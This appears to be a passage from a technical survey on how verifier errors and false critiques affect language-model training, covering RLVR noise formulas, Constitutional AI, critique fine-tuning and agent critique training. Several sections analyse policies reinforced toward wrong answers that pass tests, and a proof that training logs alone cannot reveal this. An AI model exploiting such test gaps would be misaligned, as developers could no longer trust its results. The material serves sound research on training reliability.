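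The simple model does not explain everything, because language models also favor answers they can see they have already given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview to reconsider a choice. Seeing their earlier choice made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. They also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. A model can therefore be both too attached to its answer and too sensitive to criticism, and the prompt may determine which tendency has more effect.

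### From one revision to a training run

The accounting describes the text that a training method could learn from. With a = 0.70, h = 0.10 and r = 0.20, a batch of 1,000 revisions would contain:

- 630 answers that stayed right;
- 70 right answers that became wrong;
- 60 wrong answers that became right;
- 240 answers that stayed wrong.

If the policy imitates all the revisions, 310 of its examples are wrong. A perfect outcome check would remove those 310, so the only harm from the 70 harmful flips would be fewer usable examples. The experiments above did not train on the revisions, so they don't measure how much the 70 spoiled answers would change a policy trained without such a check. A model that breaks a program when a false critique is in its prompt might still write the program correctly when there is no critique.

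Training combines many revisions, so it also matters whether their errors agree. Tu and colleagues took majority votes over the answers their two models gave in different rounds. On GPQA, voting under constant "incorrect" feedback gave an average accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for the models' own feedback without voting. A false objection that suggests no particular answer seems to scatter the errors enough for a vote to remove many of them. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, peers had the opposite effect, drawing different wrong answers toward the same one. A critic that repeats one hallucinated flaw is more like those peers. But voting doesn't update a model's weights, so this is only a reason to expect repeated errors to be worse than scattered ones in training.

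Training can also change how a model responds to critiques, even when the training data contains none. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. After each stage, they told the model that its answers were wrong, whether they were or not, and compared the results with those from a neutral request to review the answers. The model's accuracy rose at every stage, but false objections lowered it by 13% after the model had imitated a stronger model, by 11% after it had imitated its own correct answers, and by 22% after a third stage, in which it learned to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones.

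Do and colleagues showed that training can also make a model more selective. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of students who corrected an answer only when the feedback identified the real mistake. They measured selectivity as the repair rate under the right diagnosis minus the average rate under the other two kinds of feedback. On arithmetic problems, this difference rose by 0.555 from nearly zero. Because h and r can move this far in either direction, a developer who measures them before a training run should measure them again during it.

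## Theory of what a wrong score and a wrong critique do to a training update

One wrong score or critique hardly affects a training run, because the run adds up small corrections from many thousands of attempts. Errors do harm when they change the average correction. Some of the results below are theorems, which hold under their stated assumptions. Others are arguments or small worked models, which only suggest how a real language model would behave.

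### Random errors in a score

Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability p (the false-accept rate) and fails a right one with probability q (the false-reject rate), and these rates depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then scores 1 − q on average and a wrong one scores p. One formula covers both cases, with a true score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

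expected score = p + (1 − p − q) × true score

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this as a theorem. It has a simple consequence for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each score. If a share a of the answers in a group is right, the expected average is p + (1 − p − q)a. Subtracting it leaves:

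- (1 − p − q)(1 − a) for a right answer;
- −(1 − p − q)a for a wrong one.

The separate p term cancels. A perfect checker would give 1 − a and −a, so on average random errors only multiply the signal by J = 1 − p − q.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, J is 0.7. Right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. If half the group is right, the group average is 0.55, so right answers differ from it by +0.35 on average and wrong ones by −0.35, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 that error-free scores would give.

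J is the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. J is zero at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, because 60% of both right and wrong answers pass. The average update is zero, so the policy only drifts at random. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes wrong answers more common.

Many checkers are far from that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on the maths benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

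Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy answers one question either rightly or wrongly, and the updates are small and free of sampling noise. If b is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. When J is positive, b falls towards 0 however noisy the checker is, and when J is negative, b rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate. This is a theorem about the model. It also implies that a policy that never gets a question right will never learn to.

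The difference in rate can be large, though. b eventually shrinks like 1/t² without false rejects but only like 1/t with them, where t is training time. Cutting wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as much total training with false rejects, rather than about three times.

J alone also doesn't determine the rate, because standard GRPO divides by σ after subtracting the average, and σ depends on which errors the checker makes. The table below applies the formula of Rad and colleagues to two checkers with J = 0.7. For large groups, it shows the gap between the average push on right answers and the average push on wrong answers, as a share of the gap under a perfect checker.

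| Share of answers that are right | 30% false accepts, no false rejects | 30% false rejects, no false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 95% | 83% | 32% |

When right answers are rare, most answers that pass are false accepts, which increase the spread of the scores without adding any signal. False accepts therefore do more harm on hard questions, and false rejects do more harm on easy ones.

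Gupta and Joshi point out that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. For an unstandardised score and a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). If the policy starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.5, a perfect checker (J = 1) raises that to 65%, and a checker with J = 0.7 raises it to 50%. More training doesn't close this gap, because the weaker signal balances the penalty at a lower accuracy.

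### Correcting for random errors

A developer who knows p and q can reverse the formula. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each score with

corrected score = (score − p) / (1 − p − q)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the corrected score is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, which are the true scores. However, the corrected scores vary more from one attempt to the next. At p = q = 0.45, a pass becomes 5.5 and a fail becomes −4.5, so a few unlucky attempts can dominate an update.

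The forward correction needs only q. It gives every token of a passing attempt a push of q and every token of a failing attempt a push of q − 1. With the same rates, these are +0.1 and −0.9. The pushes on a right answer average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and those on a wrong answer average 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. The update therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones by the same amount. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update is J times the ideal one.

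To estimate q during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 200. The model rechecks 40 of the 200 and finds 4 that are right, which suggests about 20 false rejects in all. If every accepted answer is right, there are about 120 right answers, and q is about 20/120, or 17%. The estimate depends on that assumption and on the small model's accuracy.

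Even without these corrections, the average update for any one question points in the right direction, since it too is J times the ideal one. The forward correction only subtracts a constant, 1 − q, from the original score. The backward correction restores the size of the signal, which helps if a penalty opposes it. But ordinary GRPO would cancel this effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns 1.14 and −0.29 into the same numbers as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore pass their corrected values directly to the update. If the errors are random, any advantage over ordinary GRPO on a given question must come from the size or variability of the updates.

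### Checkers that keep accepting the same wrong answer

Real errors often depend on the answer or the question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker marked 49.0% of correct answers wrong on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. They also cite a model that collapsed when researchers flipped the scores on 30% of the questions. Every attempt at a flipped question got the opposite of its true score, so J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest. The average J was 0.4, which would predict only slower learning.

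False accepts are most dangerous when the policy can produce them reliably. The function `average` from earlier should return 0 for an empty list, but suppose the tests never try one. A version that guards against this case is correct, while an unguarded version crashes on an empty list but passes every test, so it is always a false accept. Suppose the policy writes the guarded version 20% of the time, the unguarded version 60% of the time, and a version that the tests reject the remaining 20%.

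Three quarters of the wrong answers pass, so p = 0.75, q = 0 and J = 0.25. If the passes were spread randomly among the wrong answers, training would work, but slowly. The table compares that case with the real one for a policy with one adjustable number per version. Each entry is the initial rate at which exact, unstandardised updates change the version's probability.

| Version | Current probability | Tests pass 75% of wrong answers at random | Tests always pass the unguarded version |
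|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded (right) | 0.20 | +0.0104 | −0.0016 |
| Unguarded | 0.60 | −0.0108 | +0.0432 |
| Other wrong version | 0.20 | +0.0004 | −0.0416 |

In the last column, the pass rate rises while correctness falls. The two passing versions get the same score, but the wrong one appears in more attempts, so the updates reinforce it more. Its probability rises so much that the probabilities of both the right answer and the failing one fall.

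Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove when this happens in general. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning scores from automatic checks.) They assume exact, continuous updates and a fixed checker that never fails a right answer. Let A be the share of answers that pass and s the share of passing answers that are wrong. Correctness is A(1 − s), and it falls when

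A × (rate of increase of s) > (1 − s) × (rate of increase of A)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up a larger share of the passing group, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. In the example, they are 0.0120 and 0.0104.

Moya and colleagues also work out what makes s grow. One cause is the share of wrong answers among the passing ones. A larger share contributes more to the update, so growth can lead to further growth. The other cause is that changes favouring right answers over rejected ones may also favour or disfavour the wrong answers that pass. In the one-number-per-version model, this side effect always works against the wrong answers that pass, and they gain share only if they already make up more than half of the passing answers. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so the side effect can instead help them.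 For example, if the updates teach the policy to prefer short, plain loops, the unguarded version could benefit more than the guarded one and gain share even when it starts out rare.

These conditions describe one moment of training. They can hold early and fail later, or the reverse, because the policy and the effects of its updates keep changing.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot spot the problem in the logs without further information about which answers are right, even if the logs contain every question, answer, score, weight and gradient.

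The proof compares two worlds. In the first, `average` doesn't have to handle empty lists, so every version that passes the tests is right. In the second, it does, so the unguarded version is wrong. The tests are the same in both worlds, so the scores, the updates and the whole record are the same too. If a monitor raises an alarm 80% of the time in the second world, it also raises one 80% of the time in the first, where nothing is wrong.

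Knowing that some of the passing answers are wrong isn't enough either, because the record doesn't show which ones. So no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee that wrong answers become rarer without making right ones rarer. If the right and wrong passing answers were swapped, the record would be the same, and an adjustment that suppressed the wrong ones before would now suppress the right ones.

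These theorems do not apply to a monitor that uses its own knowledge of the task. For example, anyone who reads the instruction to return 0 for an empty list can see that the unguarded version is wrong. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the passing answers to find out whether they are correct. They prove that a correction based on these audits can make wrong answers rarer and right ones more common, if it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the scores.

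An accurate critique could supply the same kind of information. If the critique is that the function crashes on an empty list, the developer can run that case and add it to the tests. But the theorem assumes that audits are always right, and it gives no guarantee for a critic that sometimes reports hallucinated flaws.

### When the content of a critique cancels out

When the policy revises its answer after a critique, an outcome check can score the revision, and the policy can learn from the revision as if it had answered the question directly. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average update with this method is the same whether the critique is right, wrong or nonsense.

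The method has to correct for the fact that the critique changed which answers the policy wrote. It multiplies the update from each revision y by an importance weight:

weight = P(y | question) / P(y | question, first attempt and critique)

A revision that became ten times as likely because of the critique counts for a tenth as much. To find the average update, we add up every possible revision, multiplied by its chance of appearing after the critique:

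sum over y of P(y | question, first attempt and critique) × weight × score(y) × ∇log P(y | question)

Here ∇log P(y | question) is the change to the weights of the network that makes y more likely as a direct answer. The first factor cancels the denominator of the importance weight, leaving

sum over y of P(y | question) × score(y) × ∇log P(y | question)

This is the ordinary average update for answering the question without a critique, and no term in it depends on what the critique said.

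For example, suppose the policy writes a correct loop 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a hallucinated bug report. Of 100 revisions, 30 are correct and each counts 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 times, for a total of 80. The 70 incorrect ones each count 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 times, for a total of 20, so the weights restore the original 80/20 split.

The theorem holds only with the full weights, and only if every answer the policy might give without the critique is still possible with it. If the critique rules an answer out completely, weighting cannot restore it. The outcome score must also measure how well the revision answers the original question. If that score is sometimes wrong, the critique still cancels, but the score's errors carry over into the update.

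A true critique also cancels out, so it can't improve the average update, but it can make updates less erratic. If a good critique raises the chance of a right answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the policy gets frequent small updates from right answers instead of a rare large one. A misleading critique can make updates more erratic. If it cuts the chance from 80% to 0.1%, only 1 revision in 1,000 is right, and that revision gets a weight of 800.

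Song and colleagues drop the weights in practice because of this variation. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the natural-log probability of a whole revision differed by an average of 142 with and without the critique, a factor of about 10^62. The average difference per token was only 0.13, but these differences add up over a long answer. Limiting the weights to a narrow range is a compromise, but training without weights worked better in their experiments.

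### The bias from dropping the weights

Without the weights, the critique determines how often each kind of revision enters the update, but the outcome check still determines whether the update makes a revision more or less likely. Song and colleagues subtract the average score of the first attempts from the score of each revision. If 40% of the first attempts were right, a right revision gets 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. So if a critique hallucinates a bug and the revision breaks the program, the update makes that revision less likely, as long as the tests detect the fault.

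In a simple case, the bias from bad critiques slows learning but does not reverse it. Suppose the tests now include the empty list, and the policy writes the guarded `average` 40% of the time and the unguarded one 60% of the time, both before and after critiques. In the one-number-per-version model, the update raises the guarded version's number and lowers the unguarded version's at the same rate, 0.24. That rate would be 0.36 if critiques made every revision right, and 0.16 if they made every revision wrong.

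The result changes if the critique leads to a mistake the policy wouldn't make by itself. Suppose every critique contains the hallucinated bug from earlier, so every revision uses `range(len(numbers) - 1)`, which drops the last number. The tests reject these revisions, and each gets −0.4. In this model, penalizing one version raises the adjustable numbers of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The unguarded version's number, at 60% probability, rises by 0.24, while the guarded version's, at 40%, rises by only 0.16. The probability of a right answer therefore falls at a rate of 0.019, even though the outcome check has made no mistakes.

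The policy has learned to avoid a bug it never had, and its usual bug has become more common. With full weights, these revisions would contribute almost nothing, because the policy almost never writes them unaided. Song and colleagues also apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the first attempts, which in this example raises the probability of a right answer at a rate of 0.115. If the two updates have equal weight, the policy still improves. This worked example uses an extreme critic, so it shows that the reversal is possible but not that it is common.

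A more likely problem is an error that the outcome check doesn't see. A policy that reads the false claim about `range` may add a useless safeguard instead of breaking the loop:

```python
for i in range(len(numbers)):
    if i < len(numbers):
        total += numbers[i]
```

The condition is always true, so the function still passes and the revision gets +0.6. Suppose 1% of the policy's unaided answers and 90% of its revisions contain this line. Full weights would multiply each such revision's contribution to the update by about 1/90. Without them, each revision counts fully, and the policy learns to write the line when it has no critique.

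The choice of what to subtract from each revision's score affects this too. Subtracting the average score of the revisions would produce no update when all of them pass. Song and colleagues reject this option because the model would then often learn nothing from good critiques. If 95% of revisions pass, all eight in a group pass about two thirds of the time. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts instead lets the model learn from those groups, but it also rewards needless code that every revision shares.

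They also consider subtracting the score of the first attempt that the critique addressed. A revision that adds needless code to a right answer would then earn 1 − 1 = 0. They consider it a drawback that this option discards revisions of answers that were already right, and they show that it usually makes the updates noisier. But discarding these revisions would be a useful protection if the critic often hallucinates flaws in right answers.

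### Matching a teacher that reads the critique

In self-distillation, the policy learns to match a teacher that has the critique in its prompt, and in its basic form the method has no outcome check. Song and colleagues point out that the approach of Hübotter and colleagues does not directly optimise a reward. The signal for each token is

advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

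where the student is the policy without the critique. Suppose the student gives `- 1` after `len(numbers)` a probability of 0.10, and the false critique raises the teacher's to 0.60. When the student writes that token, its advantage is ln(0.60/0.10) = ln 6 = 1.79, and the update makes it more likely. The resulting program might fail every test without changing this number.

With a fixed teacher, the update vanishes only when the student's probability matches the teacher's, so a false critique on every attempt pulls the student towards 0.60. If the false claim appears on half the attempts and the teacher stays at 0.10 on the others, the student settles at 0.29, where its log-odds equal the average of the teacher's. If the claim appears on one attempt in twenty, the student settles at 0.11. The calculation treats the token as a choice between `- 1` and everything else. It suggests that a critic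 does much more damage by repeating one mistake than by making many unrelated ones.

When the teacher is the policy itself, it also changes during training. As the policy learns the bad token, the teacher's starting probability for that token rises too, and the same false critique can raise it further. The student then has no fixed level at which to stop raising the token's probability. This argument is not a proof, and other critiques or error messages that identify the real fault could bring the probability back down.

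### Learning to predict the critique

A policy that learns to predict critiques learns the false ones too. If a critic reports a hallucinated bug in 30% of correct loops of a certain kind, the best possible predictor gives that report a probability of 30% for such loops. This is a standard property of the prediction loss. Checking the outcomes of the answers does not change that probability, because the loss does not contain the score.

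How this affects the policy's own answers is less clear. Song and colleagues analyse an early stage of training in which the policy's answers have not yet changed. They prove that when right answers are rare, learning from scores alone needs many attempts, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the success rate. Scores may also barely move some of the internal features that the policy needs to change. Predicting critiques can move those features, and they prove that the expected squared distance after T updates is proportional to

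T × (variation) + T² × (average mismatch)²

The mismatch is the average effect on those features of the gap between the critic's words and the policy's predictions of them. The variation covers differences between critiques.

This theorem is about movement, and Song and colleagues say they do not prove an improvement in reward. It applies equally to false critiques. Unrelated false claims would mostly add to the variation, whose effect on distance grows like the square root of T. A false claim that the critic makes repeatedly adds to the mismatch, whose effect grows like T. Over 100 updates, the first effect grows 10-fold and the second 100-fold. Reading the two terms this way is an inference from the formula, which holds only near the start of training.

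### How much falsehood a critique can contain

A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, so a wrong score can misinform by no more than that. A critique can carry much more. If there are 1,024 equally plausible one-line changes to a program, naming one of them takes 10 bits, and a critique that names the wrong one gives the policy a specific edit that breaks its code. Scores could teach the same bug only if the policy wrote it unprompted and the checker kept passing it. A critique can introduce mistakes, as well as solutions, that the policy would never produce on its own.

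A critique is also easier to check than a score, because its claims can be checked one at a time, while checking a score means judging the whole answer again. Suppose a critique makes five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. All five are true only 33% of the time, so trusting the whole critique is risky. But if a judge removes 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, the average critique keeps 3.8 true claims and 0.1 false ones, which raises the share of true claims from 80% to 97%. However, filtering can't find flaws that the critique missed.

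One advantage of scores is that a developer can correct for random errors in bulk. Two numbers, p and q, describe those errors completely, and estimating them from a small sample is enough to adjust a million scores. Critiques have no equivalent pair of numbers, because a critic can make many different false claims, each pushing the policy in its own direction. A developer who knows that 20% of the claims are false still doesn't know which way to correct the update.

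## Supervised training on critiques of varied quality

Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to imitate target texts. The target may be a critique, or an answer that a model revised after reading one. Unless the developer filters the targets, the policy also learns to imitate wrong critiques and answers that wrong critiques made worse.

### Early training on revised answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic started with a model that was helpful but would also comply with harmful requests. They gave it prompts written to provoke harmful answers, then had it critique and revise its answer to each prompt four times, each time against one of 16 written principles. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 in total, along with ordinary helpful answers. The procedure had no step for removing revisions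 that followed a bad critique.

The researchers read samples from their largest model and found some reasonable critiques, but also many that were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. One likely reason is that the revision request included an instruction to remove all harmful content, which the model could follow even when the critique was poor.

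Bai and colleagues also asked for revisions directly, without a critique. A preference model trained on human judgments of which answers were less harmful scored both kinds of revision. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made hardly any difference for large ones. The researchers didn't train a second model on the direct revisions, so the comparison covers only the revisions themselves. An overstated critique will also usually make the revision more cautious, so it is unlikely to lower the harmlessness score. A separate preference model for helpfulness gave the revisions lower scores than the original answers.

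In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) wrote the feedback themselves. A model used it to write several refinements of each summary, a program selected one, and the researchers trained on those selected. They first tested whether models could follow feedback by asking them to remove up to three specified words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right more than a negligible share of the time.

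The selection step favours refinements that follow the feedback, even when the feedback is false. In 2022 the program chose the refinement whose embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) was most similar to that of the feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used feedback from many annotators and replaced this measure with InstructRM, in which a language model judges how well a refinement incorporates the feedback. With either method, if the feedback wrongly recommends using `range(len(numbers) - 1)` for the loop in `average`, and one refinement makes the change while another leaves the loop alone, the filter will tend to keep the one with the broken loop.

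### Training a model to write critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a policy to read a question and an answer and reproduce GPT-4o's critique of the answer. After training, the policy answers questions directly, without writing critiques. The training set had 50,000 questions, mostly about maths, and GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct.

The researchers inspected 50 of the critiques and found that roughly 20% contained inaccuracies, such as correct steps marked wrong, missed errors and imprecise explanations. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 11% to 33%. At 20%, the policy would have imitated about 10,000 flawed critiques.

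It improved all the same. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | Imitating critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

So the method worked even though a substantial share of the critiques were wrong. If the errors were mostly unrelated, the policy could still have learned what the critiques had in common, such as checking a solution step by step.

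These results don't show how much better the policy would have done with accurate critiques. The closest evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0% instead of 57.1% when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques. Wang and colleagues don't give an error rate for GPT-4o-mini, and a weaker critic may also write less useful explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the 5.1-point difference came from false claims.

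### Lost instruction-following

This kind of training can make a model much worse at following instructions. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the GPT-4o critiques. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Training the same model on ordinary answers left the score at 76.6%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop.

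Wang and colleagues had reported a gain on the same test, from 26.6% to 33.5%. Their base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had little of this ability to lose.

False critiques are probably not the main cause, because a policy that learns to write critiques picks up their format whether or not they are accurate. In one example from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, a question asked for a boxed "True" or "False", but the trained model ended its answer with "Conclusion: right", which is how critiques in this training data give their verdicts. The model had the right idea about the question but answered as if it were reviewing someone else's solution.

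### Critique-Guided Distillation

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues proposed a method in which the policy reads critiques during training but doesn't learn to write them:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, critiques the answer.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer, with the question, the first answer and the critique in view.
4. The policy learns to produce the refined answer when given the same three texts.

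The training input is a question, a first answer and a critique, and the target is the teacher's refined answer. After training, the policy receives only the question. The teacher here writes a new answer, unlike the teacher in self-distillation.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher and 100,000 questions, the method raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on five maths benchmarks from 41.3% to 46.9%. Training on answers that the teacher wrote from the question alone gave 43.7%, and training on the teacher's critiques gave 41.5%. The IFEval score stayed at 76.1%.

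A wrong critique can mislead both the policy, which receives it as part of the input, and the teacher, which may then produce a wrong target. The paper's most informative experiment isolates the effect on the policy.

### The same answers with different critiques

The researchers took about 10,000 of the questions and made three training sets. The questions, first answers and refined answers were identical in all three, and only the critique changed:

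- In the first set, the critique was relevant and identified the specific error in the policy's answer.
- In the second, it was a real, specific critique of an answer to some other problem.
- In the third, it was always the same generic text: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution."

They trained on each set three times with different random seeds. The table shows average scores, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

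| Benchmark | Relevant critique | Critique of another problem | Generic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.5 ± 0.6% | 53.3 ± 0.5% | 54.0 ± 0.4% |
| AMC23 | 31.7 ± 1.4% | 18.3 ± 1.7% | 26.7 ± 1.4% |
| AIME24 | 12.2 ± 1.9% | 6.7 ± 0.0% | 7.8 ± 1.9% |
| GSM8K | 85.5 ± 0.2% | 85.6 ± 0.1% | 85.7 ± 0.1% |

Relevant critiques did best on the three harder benchmarks. The critique made no difference on the easier GSM8K, where the untrained model already scored 85.3% and none of the three sets improved on that by more than half a point.

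Critiques of other problems did worse than the generic text on the harder benchmarks, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that mismatched critiques actively mislead training. This is plausible, because a model can more easily learn to ignore a sentence that never changes than detailed critiques of other problems, which differ every time. But most of the evidence comes from AMC23, where the gap is about three questions out of 40. On AIME24, the gap averages a third of a question out of 30. The standard deviations understate the uncertainty because all three runs used the same questions.

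The model also gained much of the benefit without useful critiques. It scored 50.6% on MATH-500 before this training. Training with relevant critiques added 4.9 points, the generic text added 3.4, and critiques of other problems added 2.7. The refined answers must account for most of this improvement, because they were the same in every set.

For the same reason, the experiment measures the harm from giving the policy a useless or distracting critique, not the harm from a false critique that spoils the target. Suppose one problem was to write `average`, and the target was a correct version that handles the empty list. In the second set, the critique might have been about a sorting program, but the policy would still have learned the correct version. In ordinary use of the method, a teacher that followed a critique reporting a hallucinated bug in the loop could have written `range(len(numbers)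 - 1)` into the target.

A complaint about a different problem is also a poor substitute for a hallucinated flaw, which refers to the actual answer and sounds plausible. In the second set every critique was irrelevant, whereas a real critic is wrong only some of the time. If the damage grew in proportion to the share of bad critiques, a set with 20% bad critiques would lower scores by about 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 points, or one question, on AMC23. The experiment had no mixed sets, so it's an assumption that the damage is proportional.

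### Two tests of noisy critiques

The paper also claims that the method is robust to noise in the critiques, but neither test behind this claim involved training a policy on false critiques.

In the first test, the researchers varied the share of the policy's first answers that were right across five training sets of 25,000 examples. The average score was 39.9% when half of the first answers were right, 38.6% when all were right and 36.8% when all were wrong. They infer that a mixture teaches the policy to judge whether a critique is valid. But this test changed how often critiques approved right answers or corrected wrong ones, without making any critiques less accurate. The researchers also sorted the answers by the critiques' own verdicts, so any wrong verdict would have put an answer in the wrong group.

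The second test gave nonsensical critiques to an already trained policy. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer divisible by five distinct primes, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310. An irrelevant critique in the prompt misled the untrained model, but the trained one still answered 2310. This experiment tested revision on a handful of selected problems, and it provides little evidence about critiques that are wrong but believable.

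The paper doesn't estimate how many of its critiques were wrong either. A judge model rated 20,000 of them for how informative and how specific they were. Among critiques of wrong answers, 93.7% scored at least 4 out of 5 on both scales, compared with 70.8% of critiques of right answers. Neither scale measures whether a critique is correct, so one that cites an exact line, describes a hallucinated bug and proposes a fix could score 5 on both. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial critiques still need systematic study.

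### When a critic's mistake reaches the target

One of the paper's training examples shows how a small mistake can pass from a critique into a target. The task is to find the mass of nitride ions containing 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The policy's first answer uses 7 electrons per ion. The critique correctly gives 10, and the refined answer uses that number. But the critique also gets the final multiplication slightly wrong, giving 5.605 × 10⁻³ kg instead of 5.601 × 10⁻³ kg, and the refined answer repeats the error. The teacher may have copied the mistake or made it twice.

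The critique also fails to mention that a multiplication in the first answer is wrong by a factor of ten. This did not affect the target, because the teacher recalculated the mass from the corrected number of ions. A teacher that can solve the problem without help gives some protection against bad critiques, as the revision experiments with simulated students also suggested. For example, if 20% of critiques are wrong and the teacher follows one in ten of those, they will spoil 2% of the targets. If it follows half, they will spoil 10%. (Both rates of following are invented.) The method does not check the refined answers before training, so all the spoiled ones would stay in the data.

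A further comparison suggests that the quality of critiques matters more when the policy has to write them than when it only reads them. These are average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks:

| Training method | Stronger teacher | S1.1-32B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to write critiques | 48.9% (GPT-4o) | 42.2% |
| Learning to refine answers after critiques | 50.4% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 49.0% |

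The paper reports an average of 46.9%, but the five scores it lists average 42.2%. With the weaker teacher, the first method lost 6.7 points and the second only 1.4. This makes sense because a policy that only reads a false sentence can disregard it if the target is still right. The comparison is only suggestive, because the stronger teacher differed between the two methods and a teacher's critiques can be worse in ways other than accuracy.

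### Agents that learn to explain their mistakes

For agents, a wrong critique can change the target more directly. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on two kinds of task in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. In τ²-Bench, an agent handles customers' airline bookings and retail orders under a written company policy, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that meets a customer's request.

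In a method called CAFT, the agent first attempts the tasks. A critic, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews each step. When it judges a step wrong, it writes a one-sentence critique and the action the agent should have taken. The training example includes the wrong step and a message that the step was a mistake, and the target is the critique followed by the corrected action. When the critic approves a step, the agent is trained to repeat it, with a tenth of the weight. The critic can see information that the agent cannot, such as the correct actions and how the task will be graded. After training, the agent works without a critic.

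The researchers compared several targets, using the same attempts and the same judgments from the critic. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over four models:

| Training | τ²-Bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from view | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake in view | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Critique only | 56.1% | 58.8% |
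| Critique and corrected action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Training on critiques and corrected actions together worked better than training on corrected actions alone for every model on both benchmarks. The average gain over the usual method, which hides the mistake, was 8.4 points. One small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, gained 27.3 points on WebShop, and without that result the average gain would be 5.6 points.

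Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions alone. But a critique such as "I skipped the required verification" also implies what the agent should have done, so the policy may not have learned only from explanations of what went wrong.

In this method, if the critic hallucinates a flaw in a correct action, the policy learns to call that action a mistake and take another one. If the critic misses a flaw, the policy learns to repeat the wrong action, though with less weight. Nitpicks were also a problem on τ²-Bench, where Zeng and colleagues had to stop the critic from marking nearly every step as wrong. They had it label which steps were critical to success and kept only those for training.

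They also tested a less reliable critic by hiding the privileged information from it. The critic reviewed the same attempts again, and the researchers trained three smaller models on the new data. These are their results on τ²-Bench:

| Model | Untrained | Corrected actions only, informed critic | Critiques and corrected actions, informed critic | Critiques and corrected actions, uninformed critic |
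|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

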